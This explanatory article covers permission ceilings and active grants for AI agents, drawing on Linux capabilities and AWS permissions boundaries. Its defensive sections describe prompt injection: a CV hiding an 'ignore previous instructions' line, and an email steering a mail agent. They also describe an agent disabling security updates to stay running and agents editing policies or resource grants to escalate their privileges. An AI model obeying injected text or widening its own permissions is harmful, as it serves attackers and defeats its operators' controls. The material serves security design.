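# Permission Ceilings and Active Grants for AI Agents

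## What a permission ceiling and an active grant are

A permission ceiling is the largest set of permissions that a person, a program or an AI agent may receive without a change of policy. An active grant is a permission that the holder can use now. Many computer systems separate the two. An administrator approves a wide set of permissions in advance, and a later step activates those the current work requires. Operating systems and company access systems worked this way long before AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides what actions to take towards a goal.

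A permission is an allowed operation on a resource, such as deleting messages in a mailbox. For example, a company might decide that an office agent working on an employee's mailbox may at most read, send and delete mail. These three permissions make up the agent's permission ceiling. Today the employee wants a summary of the morning's messages, which requires only reading. If the company switches on reading alone, the agent has one active grant. Sending and deleting are then dormant permissions, which are within the ceiling but switched off. Switching one of them on is called activation.

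Suppose the company instead switches on all three permissions on the first day and leaves them on. Sending and deleting are now unused rather than dormant, because the agent could use them at any moment even though today's task does not need them. An unused permission takes one less step to misuse than a dormant one, which must be activated first. Standing access means grants that persist whether or not a task needs them.

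An agent's baseline is the set of permissions it holds when no task needs more. Write B for the baseline, H for what the agent holds at a given moment, and C for the ceiling. Then

B ⊆ H ⊆ C

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left also belongs to the set on the right. If the mail agent's baseline is reading, then B = {read} and C = {read, send, delete}. When the employee asks for a reply to a customer, H grows from {read} to {read, send}, and it should shrink again once the reply has gone out. The dormant permissions are whatever is in C and outside H. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, state the same relation in other words: they call the outer set the "envelope" and keep "ceiling" for combinations of permissions that an agent must never hold together.

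The three sets describe what the company's records allow. Effective authority is everything the agent can in fact cause to happen now, including through credentials and tools within its reach, so it can extend beyond H and even beyond C. Suppose the mail agent can also use a calendar tool that has its own password and sends invitations with a free-text field. The agent can then write to outsiders while its permission to send mail is off. Parkinson and colleagues count credentials inside tools, and access tokens that tool servers retain, among the reasons a system that issues permissions can lose track of what an agent can do.

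### Least privilege, by task and by job

The reason for holding less than the ceiling is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege.

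If the principle were applied strictly, an administrator would have to work out a new set of permissions for every task. Organisations settled for coarser permissions. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) described a system in which an administrator attaches permissions to roles such as doctor, pharmacist or bank teller, and then assigns people to those roles. They too invoked least privilege, but by "job" they meant a person's occupation. The administrator identifies what the occupation involves and gives the person only the permissions needed for it.

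Roles appealed because they made permissions easier to manage. A new employee joins an existing role, and an employee who leaves loses every role at once. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought roles "the only logical choice" for an organisation with high staff turnover. NIST, the US standards institute where both worked, explains that roles stay relatively stable, while users and permissions are numerous and may change rapidly. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) adds that putting a person into a role usually takes less technical skill than deciding which permissions the role should have, and that without roles it can be hard to find out who may do what.

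A role covers everything its members do over months, so most of its permissions are unused at any given minute. The surplus is larger where controls are less precise. According to *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control*, someone in a job category may have more access than the job needs because tailoring access is difficult. Role-based systems can partly address this. In the model of Sandhu and colleagues, a user opens a session and activates only some of the available roles, so a powerful role can stay inactive until the work requires it. However, their basic model leaves the choice of roles entirely to the user, and it does not cover control over sequences of operations, such as the steps from a purchase request to an order.

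### Three kinds of ceiling

"The most that a holder may have" can mean different things in practice, depending on what stands between the ceiling and an active grant.

A ceiling can limit what agents may be granted without granting anything itself. For example, a company might limit its office agents to reading, sending and deleting mail. Under this rule, an agent still cannot read any mail until someone separately grants it that permission.

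A ceiling can also be a reserve, a set of permissions that the holder can activate freely. The session model above works this way, as do Linux's permitted and effective sets, where a program can turn on privileges it already holds. A reserve protects against mistakes. If deletion is off, a bug in the code that sorts messages cannot delete any of them unless the program also runs the activation step.

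Eligibility means that the holder may request a permission but cannot use it until someone or something else approves. The idea is old. Saltzer and Schroeder called it a "prescript", a rule that the user must follow before gaining access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Just-in-time access, which a system activates on request for a limited time, often works this way.

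How dangerous a dormant permission is depends on who can activate it. If an attacker takes control of the mail agent while only reading is on, a pure limit lets them read mail, but they must find another way to get a grant to send it. With a reserve, the attacker can send and delete mail after issuing one more command, so the dormant permissions are nearly as useful to them as active ones. Eligibility falls somewhere between the two, and how much it protects depends on the approver. A colleague who knows that the task was to summarize mail may well refuse a request to delete the mailbox. But if a rule automatically approves every request from a registered agent, eligibility works like a reserve that takes longer to activate.

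### What differs when the holder is an AI agent

An administrator can predict, at least roughly, which permissions an ordinary program will use, because it follows steps that its programmers wrote. An AI agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries, gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Every permission that agent used could have been appropriate for another purpose.

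Agents also make it harder to tell on whose behalf an action happens. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the person who made a request, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that carries it out may all be separate. Planning steps, retrieved documents and the work of other agents can come between the request and the action. A valid credential shows that the agent may delete mail, but it is very little evidence that the employee wanted these messages deleted.

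Human access control relies on having time to catch mistakes, and an agent's speed removes some of that time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. They also describe systems that check permissions only at start-up and keep relying on the stored result, which an attacker can exploit after circumstances have changed. A person who activates a permission by mistake may notice before doing much with it, but an agent can activate a permission and use it hundreds of times before anyone opens the alert.

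An agent's tasks also vary in the permissions they need. Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. The user then asks it to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code. Any fixed set of permissions large enough for both tasks is too large for the summary. Human roles have the same defect, but there is less reason to tolerate it in agents, because their tasks usually arrive as explicit requests and software could in principle adjust the permissions each time.

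### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The difference that matters most for dormant and unused permissions is that agents act on what they read. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (December 2025), describes a recruitment system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

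David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop this with queries that keep data separate from commands, so the database never executes what a visitor typed. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that text came from the user or a stranger. Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking outside content or training models to give it less weight, but David C thinks it may never be fully fixed.

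Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) observe in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* that a mail agent asked only to summarise a message has no need to send, forward or delete. If those tools are available while the agent reads an attacker's email, the only defence is for the model to refuse the attacker's instructions. If only reading is switched on, the attacker's text can still distort the summary, but it cannot make the agent forward the mailbox unless the agent can activate sending on its own or has another way to send.

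Security engineers call this general pattern the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its own authority for that person's purposes. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates code, to write usage statistics to a file, so engineers gave the compiler permission to write to any file in its home directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

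Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its home directory, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. In the terms above, write access to the billing file was also an unused permission, because the compiler needed write access to only one file in the directory but had it for all of them.

Tymshare's engineers could repair the compiler by making it choose explicitly between its two authorities, although Hardy disliked the added complexity. An agent is harder to repair because the confusion occurs inside the model, where instructions and data mix. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. The same article cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that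 while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule would stop the mail agent from reading the mailbox, since a stranger who writes to the employee has no right to read it. David C applies the rule to privileged tools, so this agent would be unable to send or delete mail while a stranger's message is in its context.

### Three meanings of "capability"

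The word "capability" has three unrelated meanings in writing on this subject. The Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* defines a capability as one of the units into which Linux divides the powers of the superuser, the account that bypasses the system's permission checks. For example, a program can hold the capability to set the system clock without holding the superuser's other powers.

In capability-based security, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and proves the holder's right to use it. Hardy favoured capabilities as the way to prevent confused deputies. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the engineers would give it another for the statistics file, and the compiler would use the matching capability for each write. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

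AI researchers mostly use "capability" for what a model is able to do, such as finding a flaw in a program. Iyer and Suresh Babu use it in two senses. They define the problem of capability as whether a model can pick the right tool and call it correctly, but the "capability minimization" in their title means withholding tools. A model's ability and an agent's permissions vary independently. A clumsy model with full access to a mailbox can delete every message in it, which a very able model with only read access can't do.

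### Three questions for any design

Systems with ceilings differ in vocabulary and detail, but three questions bring out what separates them.

1. Who can raise the ceiling? Saltzer and Schroeder observed that finding out whether a person can reach a file means checking whether that person can change the file's access rules, and then who can change the right to change them. If the mail agent's account can edit the company's policy on agents, its limit of three permissions holds only until the agent edits it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges.

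2. What outside the agent must happen before a permission becomes usable? For a reserve the answer is nothing. For an eligibility it may be a person's approval, a rule or a check against the task, and much depends on whether the approver knows anything about the request beyond what the agent reports.

3. When does the system withdraw the permission? It can do so when the task finishes, at a set time, or never. Saltzer and Schroeder already saw the difficulty in cutting access short: immediate withdrawal may severely disrupt work in progress, while letting the user finish may expose data that the owner has just realised is sensitive. A permission to send one reply that stays on after the reply has gone is standing access, and the next message the agent reads may come from anyone.

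## Linux capabilities: programs that switch on their own privileges

Linux sets a ceiling on the privileges of each running program and lets the program hold privileges under that ceiling in reserve, switching them on itself. The design grew out of an effort to divide the power of the superuser account, also called root, into separate privileges. Programs run by root bypass the permission checks of the kernel, the core of the system that controls access to files and hardware.

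### Set-user-ID programs

Ordinary users sometimes need some of root's privileges. *Linux Capabilities* (Hallyn and Morgan, 2008) gives the example of changing a password. Users must be able to change their own passwords, but not to read or change anyone else's. Unix handles this with the set-user-ID bit, which Dennis Ritchie invented and Bell Laboratories applied to patent in 1973. A program with this bit set on its file runs with the permissions of the file's owner, whoever starts it. Root owns the password program, so the program can edit the shared password file for any user.

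A set-user-ID program can also temporarily give up its extra access. The GNU C library manual describes a game that records scores in a file belonging to an account called "games". When the user jdoe starts the game, the resulting process (a running program) has three user IDs. The real ID, which identifies who started it, is jdoe. The effective ID, which decides most access checks, is games. The game can set its effective ID to jdoe during play, and the saved ID, which is also games, lets it switch back when it has a score to write.

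To give up the access permanently, a process has to remove the privileged ID from all three places. *Setuid Demystified*, by Chen, Wagner and Dean, reports that programmers often got this wrong. Setuid, a common request to the kernel, changes all three IDs in some circumstances and only the effective ID in others, and it returns the same success code either way.

Switching IDs also left root's power undivided. The network tool ping needs to send specially crafted packets, which ordinary programs may not do. As a set-user-ID program owned by root, ping could also alter any user's files and load new code into the kernel, so a flaw in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Linux 2.2 therefore divided root's power into separate privileges called capabilities. The one ping needs is CAP_NET_RAW. *Linux-Privs*, Morgan's draft specification (1997), centred the change on separating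 identity from privilege, so that running as user 0 would no longer be what made a program powerful.

For years the Linux kernel supported only part of the capabilities design. Since version 2.6.24, an administrator can attach privileges to a program file, so that ping gets CAP_NET_RAW and nothing else. Hallyn and Morgan reasoned that "programs, not people, exercise privilege", and that a system should trust only programs written to use privilege properly.

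### The five sets

The kernel keeps five sets of privileges for each thread (a single line of execution within a process). The Linux man-pages define them as follows.

- The permitted set holds the privileges that the thread may activate. It is the thread's ceiling for now.
- The effective set holds the privileges that the kernel consults when it checks a request. These are the active grants, and they always form a subset of the permitted set.
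- The inheritable set holds privileges that the thread carries along when it executes another program. They become usable there only if the new program's file also lists them as inheritable.
- The bounding set limits what a thread can gain from a program file. Like the permissions boundaries of Amazon's cloud service AWS, it grants nothing by itself.
- The ambient set, which Linux added in version 4.3, holds privileges that pass to ordinary programs whose files carry no privileges of their own. A privilege can be ambient only while it is both permitted and inheritable.

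A program file has its own permitted and inheritable sets, and a single effective bit that determines whether the program starts with its permitted privileges already on.

### What the kernel computes when a program starts

A process runs a new program by making a request called execve, which replaces its current code. The kernel then computes new capability sets for the process. P stands for the process's sets before execution, P′ for its sets afterwards, and F for the file's sets. The symbol ∩ means the privileges that two sets share, ∪ means those in either set, and ∅ is the empty set.

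P′(ambient) = ∅ if the file is privileged, otherwise P(ambient)

P′(permitted) = P′(ambient) ∪ (P(inheritable) ∩ F(inheritable)) ∪ (F(permitted) ∩ P(bounding))

P′(effective) = P′(permitted) if the file's effective bit is on, otherwise P′(ambient)

A file is privileged if it has any capabilities, the set-user-ID bit, or the set-group-ID bit. The inheritable and bounding sets do not change.

The permitted set has three sources. One is P(inheritable) ∩ F(inheritable), the privileges that are in the inheritable sets of both the process and the file. Hallyn and Morgan give the example of a student administrator who receives the privilege to bypass file permissions as an inheritable privilege at login. They mark the deletion program rm to accept this privilege, so the student can use rm to delete a file that belongs to root. When the student tries the same with unlink, another deletion program,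 the kernel refuses because the program's file is not marked.

F(permitted) ∩ P(bounding) is the set of privileges that the program file grants to anyone who runs it, except those the bounding set excludes. Ping gets its one privilege this way. P′(ambient) adds the privileges that a process passes to an ordinary helper program.

The formula does not include the old permitted set, P(permitted). A non-root process therefore loses its permitted privileges when it executes another program, unless one of the three sources supplies them again.

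By default, when a process running as root executes a program, the kernel treats the file's permitted and inheritable sets as full and its effective bit as on, so the process receives every capability in its inheritable and bounding sets. Settings called securebits can turn off this special treatment of root for a process and its descendants.

### A server with two privileges

Suppose an administrator installs a small time server. It has to listen on a low port, one of the network addresses below 1024 that Linux reserves for privileged programs, and it occasionally corrects the system clock. The administrator puts both privileges, CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE and CAP_SYS_TIME, in the file's permitted set and leaves the effective bit off. An ordinary user then starts the server from a process whose bounding set contains every privilege except the one for the clock. The inheritable and ambient sets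 are empty. The kernel computes

P′(permitted) = ∅ ∪ ∅ ∪ ({low ports, clock} ∩ P(bounding)) = {low ports}

P′(effective) = P′(ambient) = ∅

The server starts with one dormant privilege and no active ones. To listen on its port, it calls capset, which lets a thread change its own sets, and requests an effective set of {low ports}. The kernel allows this because the requested set is a subset of the permitted set. Once the port is open, the server can call capset again to switch the privilege off. If it requests the clock privilege, the kernel refuses, and the server can't use capset to add that privilege to the permitted set because capset can only shrink that set. A well-written server would detect that the privilege is missing and not try to set the clock.

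Now suppose the administrator had turned the effective bit on. The bit exists for older programs that don't use capset and need their privileges active from the start. The kernel treats any program with the bit on as unable to detect a missing privilege, so it checks whether the process obtained every privilege in the file's permitted set. Here the set contains two privileges and the process obtained only one, so execution fails with the error EPERM, "operation not permitted". The server never runs, although it could have opened its port. The administrator can fix this by removing the clock privilege from the file's permitted set or supplying it through the inheritable sets.

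An earlier failure in Sendmail, a mail program, helps explain this seemingly excessive refusal. Sendmail used to run as root and gave up root's identity before carrying out risky requests for a user. Chen and colleagues describe how a bug in Linux before version 2.2.16 let an attacker start Sendmail without the privilege it needed to change user IDs freely. Sendmail's call to setuid then returned success but changed only the effective ID, leaving root in the saved ID. Anyone who later took control of Sendmail could switch back to root. Hallyn and Morgan warned that the bounding set could also disable safety measures in other old programs by removing a privilege, though only a privileged user could arrange it. In 2008 they were still considering the rule that now makes execution fail.

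### Activation needs nobody's consent

Hallyn and Morgan's sample code for a modified ping prepares three privilege states: on, off and dropped. The program can switch from off to on with one call. According to the Linux man-pages, the new effective set only has to be within the permitted set. No person approves the change, and no other process has to check that ping has a packet to send.

Switching privileges off between uses still protects against mistakes. If a bug makes the time server try to open the wrong low port while its privilege is off, the kernel returns an error. *Security In-Depth for Linux Software* (Tinnes and Evans, 2009) recommends partially switching user IDs to protect against confused deputies. An attacker who can only choose a file name or a port number for the program benefits only from the privileges that are on at that moment.

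Leaving a privilege switched off doesn't stop an attacker whose own code runs inside the process from using it. That code can make the same capset call as the program's own code to switch the privilege on, and the kernel can't distinguish between the two. Tinnes and Evans call dropping privileges in this case "useless if it's revertible". An attacker running code inside the time server could switch on the low-port privilege, but could not use capset to gain the clock privilege, because the bounding set kept it out of the permitted set.

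Programmers can get stronger protection by moving the privilege into another process. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, call this privilege separation, in which parts of one application run at different levels of privilege. Tinnes and Evans use it in vsftpd, a file-transfer server. Before login, a process with almost no rights reads the client's input and passes the user name and password to a process that runs as root. The two exchange short messages in a simple format, and the root process has to treat every request as possibly hostile. An attacker who takes control of the exposed process can only request privileged operations, so the protection depends on how well the root process checks those requests.

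### Dropping a privilege for good

A thread that removes a privilege from its permitted set can regain it only by executing a file that confers it, either a set-user-ID program owned by root or one with the privilege attached. A process can block this route too, using Hallyn and Morgan's method of emptying both the bounding set and the inheritable set. Neither the process nor its descendants can then regain any privilege, whatever they execute. The method predates the ambient set but also empties it, because the kernel removes a privilege from the ambient set as soon as that privilege leaves the inheritable set.

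So a running process cannot raise its own ceiling through capset, and nobody can restore a privilege to its bounding set. An administrator can change the program file instead. Attaching privileges to files requires the CAP_SETFCAP privilege, and a process that holds it can prepare a file with more privileges and then execute it. The bounding set is the remaining limit in that case.

Withdrawing a privilege also depends on the program. Linux sets no time limit on a permitted privilege, so a server that needs a low port for a millisecond at start-up can keep the privilege for months unless its programmer wrote code to drop it. To do that, the programmer must find the last point at which the program could need the privilege, which Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) call "tedious temporal reasoning" in *Transforming Code to Drop Dead Privileges*. They built a compiler, AutoPriv, to help. Two decades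 after Linux introduced these privileges, Criswell, Zhou and colleagues (2019) wrote in *PrivAnalyzer* that no method existed for measuring how much safety programs gain from switching and dropping them, and built a tool to measure it.

### Lowering the bounding set

If an administrator removes a privilege from the bounding set, a process that already has it in its permitted set keeps it and can go on activating it. The bounding set applies when a process executes a file or adds to its inheritable set.

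The inheritable set also survives, and its privileges can carry over when the process executes a new program. In the formula, the bounding set masks F(permitted) but not P(inheritable) ∩ F(inheritable). Hallyn and Morgan demonstrate the difference with ping. When they remove CAP_NET_RAW from the bounding set and run ping as an ordinary user, it fails. When they repeat the test with CAP_NET_RAW in the inheritable sets of both the process and the file, ping works, even though the bounding set still excludes that capability.

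Once a privilege is missing from both the bounding and the inheritable set, the kernel refuses to add it back to the inheritable set. An administrator who wants to seal off a container, a group of processes isolated from the rest of the machine, therefore has to remove the privilege from both. Hallyn and Morgan also see a use for removing it only from the bounding set. A container could withhold the privilege to create device files from everything inside it except one trusted program, which receives it by inheritance. That is a reasonable design if chosen deliberately, but an administrator who forgets about the inheritable set can create the same arrangement by accident.

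### Privileges nearly as broad as root

Splitting root's power helps only if the pieces are small, and one piece, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, is very large. It covers mounting file systems, changing the machine's name, setting disk quotas and dozens of other operations. Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, found that 451 of the 1,167 privilege checks in the Linux 3.2 source code, or 39%, were for CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Device drivers and code for less common processors might have inflated the figure, so he also calculated the share without them. It had risen from 16% (23 of 147) in Linux 2.2, where the privileges first appeared, to 30% (167 of 552) in Linux 3.2. In an August 2019 update, posted in *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"* on the Linux news site LWN, he reported that the share of all checks was just over 45% in Linux 5.2.

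Kerrisk explains that developers who add a feature have to pick a privilege to guard it, with little guidance and no central authority to ask. They often pick CAP_SYS_ADMIN because system administrators will probably use the feature and the privilege has "admin" in its name. Each choice is defensible, but together they allowed a program holding CAP_SYS_ADMIN to do more under Linux 3.2 than under 2.2, without anyone deciding to give that program more power. Because so many operations require CAP_SYS_ADMIN, it is also the privilege that administrators are most likely to have to grant.

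Developers have created narrower privileges for some of CAP_SYS_ADMIN's powers, including CAP_SYSLOG for the system log in Linux 2.6.37 and CAP_PERFMON for performance monitoring in Linux 5.8. New programs can therefore ask for less, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN is hardly narrower and still permits performance monitoring. Kerrisk had recommended this kind of overlap so that existing programs would keep working. The Linux man-pages advise developers against dividing privileges too finely, because the total number should stay manageable, and describe one highly specific privilege as probably a mistake.

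CAP_SYS_ADMIN is the worst case, but other privileges can also give an attacker full root. In grsecurity's *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2011), Brad Spengler, who develops security extensions for Linux, examined whether an attacker with any one of the 35 privileges then in the kernel could obtain the rest. He assumed that the attacker could run arbitrary code with that privilege on an otherwise ordinary system without additional containment. He judged 19 of the privileges equivalent to full root, three of them only on systems set up in particular ways. On his own machine, every system service that needed any privilege after start-up needed at least one of the 19.

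Much of the later disagreement was about that assumption. One reader commenting on LWN's *Spengler* (2011), a news item on the post, imagined a service with a bug that lets an attacker write to any file path. If the service runs as root, the attacker can immediately overwrite the password file, but if it holds only a privilege unrelated to files, the attacker needs a second flaw to use that privilege. Another reader added that about 15 privileges do limit an attacker even after a complete takeover. In the later discussion, Serge Hallyn, who maintains this part of the kernel, pointed out that a process normally loses its privileges when it executes another program, so tricking it into starting a command shell does not by itself produce a root shell.

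A critic answered that the whole purpose of the division was to reduce the damage from a compromised program, and that a privilege which eventually leads to root doesn't serve that purpose, since delay means little to a patient attacker. This is a good argument against relying on the 19 broad privileges to contain hostile code, but it doesn't apply when a bug gives the attacker less than full control. In those cases, a partial division prevents real attacks.

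The time server is fairly safe by this measure, since Spengler knew of no way to gain root from either of its privileges. Even so, *Notes concerning wider use of capabilities*, which accompanies the standard Linux library for managing these privileges, describes the ability to use any low port as "still a formidable privilege". An attacker who takes over the server could impersonate the machine's login service and collect the passwords people type.

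## AWS permissions boundaries: limits that grant nothing

A Linux program can switch on any privilege in its permitted set. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents storage, databases and computers to companies, offers a stricter ceiling called a permissions boundary. A separate policy must still grant each permission within the boundary. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* defines the boundary as the maximum that such policies can grant to one user or role. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is the part of AWS that controls who may do what.

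### The layers of an AWS permission

An identity in IAM is either a user or a role. A user typically has lasting credentials. A person or program that takes on a role gets a session with temporary credentials, and AWS treats that session, rather than the role, as the party making each request. An agent on AWS normally runs in a role session.

A policy is a document that allows or denies actions on resources. Its effect depends on where an administrator puts it.

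- An identity-based policy belongs to a user or role and grants it permissions.
- A resource-based policy belongs to a resource, such as a storage bucket that holds files, and grants access to the identities it lists.
- A permissions boundary belongs to a user or role and only limits what that identity can do.
- A session policy limits a single session. Whoever starts the session supplies the policy at that moment.
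- Organisation-wide limits cover whole accounts. Service control policies restrict the identities in an account, and resource control policies restrict access to its resources.

Leave resource-based policies aside for now. Let G be the actions that the identity-based policies grant, L those the boundary allows, S those the session policy allows, and O those the organisation-wide limits allow. Let D be the actions that any policy explicitly denies. Then

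usable = (G ∩ L ∩ S ∩ O) − D

Leaving out a permissions boundary or session policy removes no permissions. AWS refuses any request that no policy allows, which it calls an implicit deny. An explicit deny is a written rule that refuses a request. According to *How AWS enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access* (AWS, 2025), a single explicit deny in any layer causes AWS to refuse the request, whatever the other layers allow.

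The intersection of a boundary and a policy can be empty. AWS describes a user, Shirley, whose boundary allows every action in three services, for storage, monitoring and virtual machines. Her only identity-based policy lets her create IAM users. Because her boundary doesn't allow that action, Shirley can do nothing.

### An agent with five granted actions

Suppose a company runs an agent that prepares sales reports. The agent's role has a policy that grants reading, writing and deleting files, sending email, and reading stored passwords. Its permissions boundary allows reading and writing files, sending email, and querying the customer database. The agent needs to update one report, so the program that starts it passes a session policy that allows only reading and writing files. The organisation-wide limits permit all of these actions, and no policy contains an explicit deny.

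The agent can therefore read and write files. The session policy blocks email, the boundary blocks deletion and passwords, and nobody has granted the database query.

An attacker who could rewrite the role's policy or its boundary would gain no extra permissions in this session, because the session policy still allows only two actions. AWS fixes the session policy when the session starts, so the attacker would have to start another session of the same role without a session policy.

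| What the attacker rewrites | Usable in the current session | Usable in a new session with no session policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | read files, write files | read files, write files, send email |
| Granting policy, to allow everything | read files, write files | read files, write files, send email, query database |
| Boundary, to allow everything | read files, write files | read files, write files, delete files, send email, read passwords |
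| Both | read files, write files | everything the organisation-wide limits permit |

Rewriting the boundary exposes the passwords only because someone had already granted access to them. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* warns that removing a boundary may increase what a user can do. If an administrator relies on a boundary to limit an overly broad grant, the excess permissions take effect as soon as someone removes the boundary.

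The session policy doesn't reliably restrict the agent if the agent's own code can start sessions, because that code also chooses their policies. The agent could then start a new session that allows sending email, much as a Linux program can activate a capability in its permitted set. It is safer for a separate program to start the session and give the agent only the resulting credentials. The company can arrange this by leaving the agent out of the role's trust policy, which determines who may assume the role.

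### Grants that escape the boundary

Resource-based policies complicate this calculation. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* explains that when the identity and the resource belong to the same account, a grant on either is normally enough. Whether the boundary limits a grant on the resource in that account depends on how the resource's policy identifies the recipient.

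- If the policy grants access to a role, the role's boundary and the session policy both limit the grant.
- If it grants access to one particular session of a role, neither limits it.
- If it grants access to an IAM user, the user's boundary does not limit it.
- IAM users can also create temporary "federated" sessions for other people. A grant to such a session escapes the boundary and the session policy, but a grant to the user who created the session does not escape them when the session makes the request.
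- If it grants access to everyone through a wildcard and then uses a condition, aws:PrincipalArn, to narrow this to one role, neither the boundary nor the session policy limits it.

In each of these exceptions, the grant escapes only an implicit deny. An explicit deny still blocks the request, and so do the organisation-wide limits, which AWS checks before it looks at the resource's policy. For a role, write R₁ for grants to the role itself and R₂ for grants to the session or through the wildcard. The full calculation is then

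usable = ([((G ∪ R₁) ∩ L ∩ S) ∪ R₂] ∩ O) − D

The boundary limits a grant that names the role, but not a wildcard grant to "everyone, provided they are this role." An administrator could reasonably assume that the two are equivalent.

AWS illustrates the difference between the two kinds of deny with an employee called Nikhil. His boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords and keys. If someone edits the bucket's policy to let Nikhil add files, he still can't, but he can read a secret if someone edits that secret's policy to let him. Similarly, if a password's policy granted access to the sales agent's current session, the agent could read the password, even though its boundary and session policy both omit it. A company that never wants the agent to read passwords should explicitly deny it that access.

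### Who can change the boundary

AWS introduced permissions boundaries so that central security teams could let developers write roles. According to AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries*, the central teams often had to write every role themselves, which delayed developers, and they lacked the context to judge what each application needed. Developers can now do this work if they attach a boundary that the central team controls to each role.

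This arrangement depends on several rules. In AWS's longer example, an administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create users, but only with a particular boundary. She also bars him from removing users' boundaries and from editing or deleting the policies that define their boundaries or his own. When Zhang forgets to attach the boundary to a new user, the request fails.

Zhang's boundary does not allow him to access files in S3, Amazon's storage service, but he can create a user who can. AWS notes that María therefore "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3". Likewise, a boundary on an agent that can create identities does not cap the agent's effective authority, which includes whatever those identities can do.

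Agents already help write policies that grant permissions. In November 2025, AWS released IAM Policy Autopilot, a free tool that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor can use to draft policies from an application's source code (AWS, 2025). If an assistant drafts too broad a policy, by mistake or because of a prompt injection, and a developer accepts it, a permissions boundary still limits what the policy can grant. AWS's guidance on AI agents, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, lists missing boundaries as a common mistake because without them agents can edit policies and escalate their own privileges.

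The same page describes the boundary as a ceiling that "can't be exceeded even if the agent's policies are modified". This is true of identity-based policies but not of all policies, given the exceptions above. If an agent can edit a resource's policy, it could grant its own session actions on that resource that its boundary omits.

If a company uses an AWS-maintained policy as a boundary, AWS can raise the company's ceiling by updating that policy. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess*, a page on a website that tracks these updates, lists 3,061 actions in one such policy and 113 versions since 2019. When used as a grant, the policy lets its holder read some stored secrets and the files in every S3 bucket.

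Wildcards have a similar effect. IAMTrail's *AgentRegistryFullAccess* covers an AWS policy that allows every action in a registry service for agents, including any that AWS adds later. A company's own boundary also grows this way if it contains an entry such as "s3:*". Listing actions one by one avoids this, but a boundary is limited to 6,144 characters, which somewhat encourages wildcards. AWS suggests writing several boundaries for different business functions and letting developers choose among them.

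### AWS's advice for agents

AWS recommends setting broad limits on the service identity, the role under which the agent runs, and narrower limits on each transaction, through a session policy and conditions such as the network a request comes from. It recommends enforcing limits that depend on the user at the resource, which checks whose request the agent is carrying out. For example, if an intern asks the sales agent for salary figures, the salary database can deny the request even though the agent's role has access to it.

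Sessions should last 15 to 60 minutes, after which their credentials expire. The boundary does not expire, and neither does a role that an agent creates during a session. To handle this, AWS's own system for temporary delegated access uses one set of limits for the session and permissions boundaries for any roles created through it, according to AWS's *Understanding permissions*.

AWS recommends generating a role's permissions policy from its logged use. The CloudTrail service records requests, and IAM Access Analyzer turns the record into a policy that covers the actions the role has used. AWS also advises quarterly reviews to find and remove permissions that are no longer needed.

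Basing a policy on logs works better for a role than for a single task. Suppose the sales agent updates reports daily, emails customers monthly and deletes old files once a quarter. A policy based on one week of logs would probably block the email. A policy based on a full quarter would allow all three activities every day, even when the agent only has to update a report. Logs may also include actions the agent should not have taken. Narrowing a session's permissions requires information about the current task, which a company could try to infer from the text of the request.

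It can also be hard to tell whose actions the logs contain. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, considers agents that run on an engineer's laptop and act on the engineer's behalf. If the logs do not separate the two, a policy generated from them for the agent will also cover the engineer's own work. Steele built a demonstration that adds the agent's identity to the CloudTrail record. It recognises coding agents by details they leave in their environment when they launch tools, and it assumes that agents generally don't try to hide. That assumption is reasonable for keeping records, but weaker as a defence against an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

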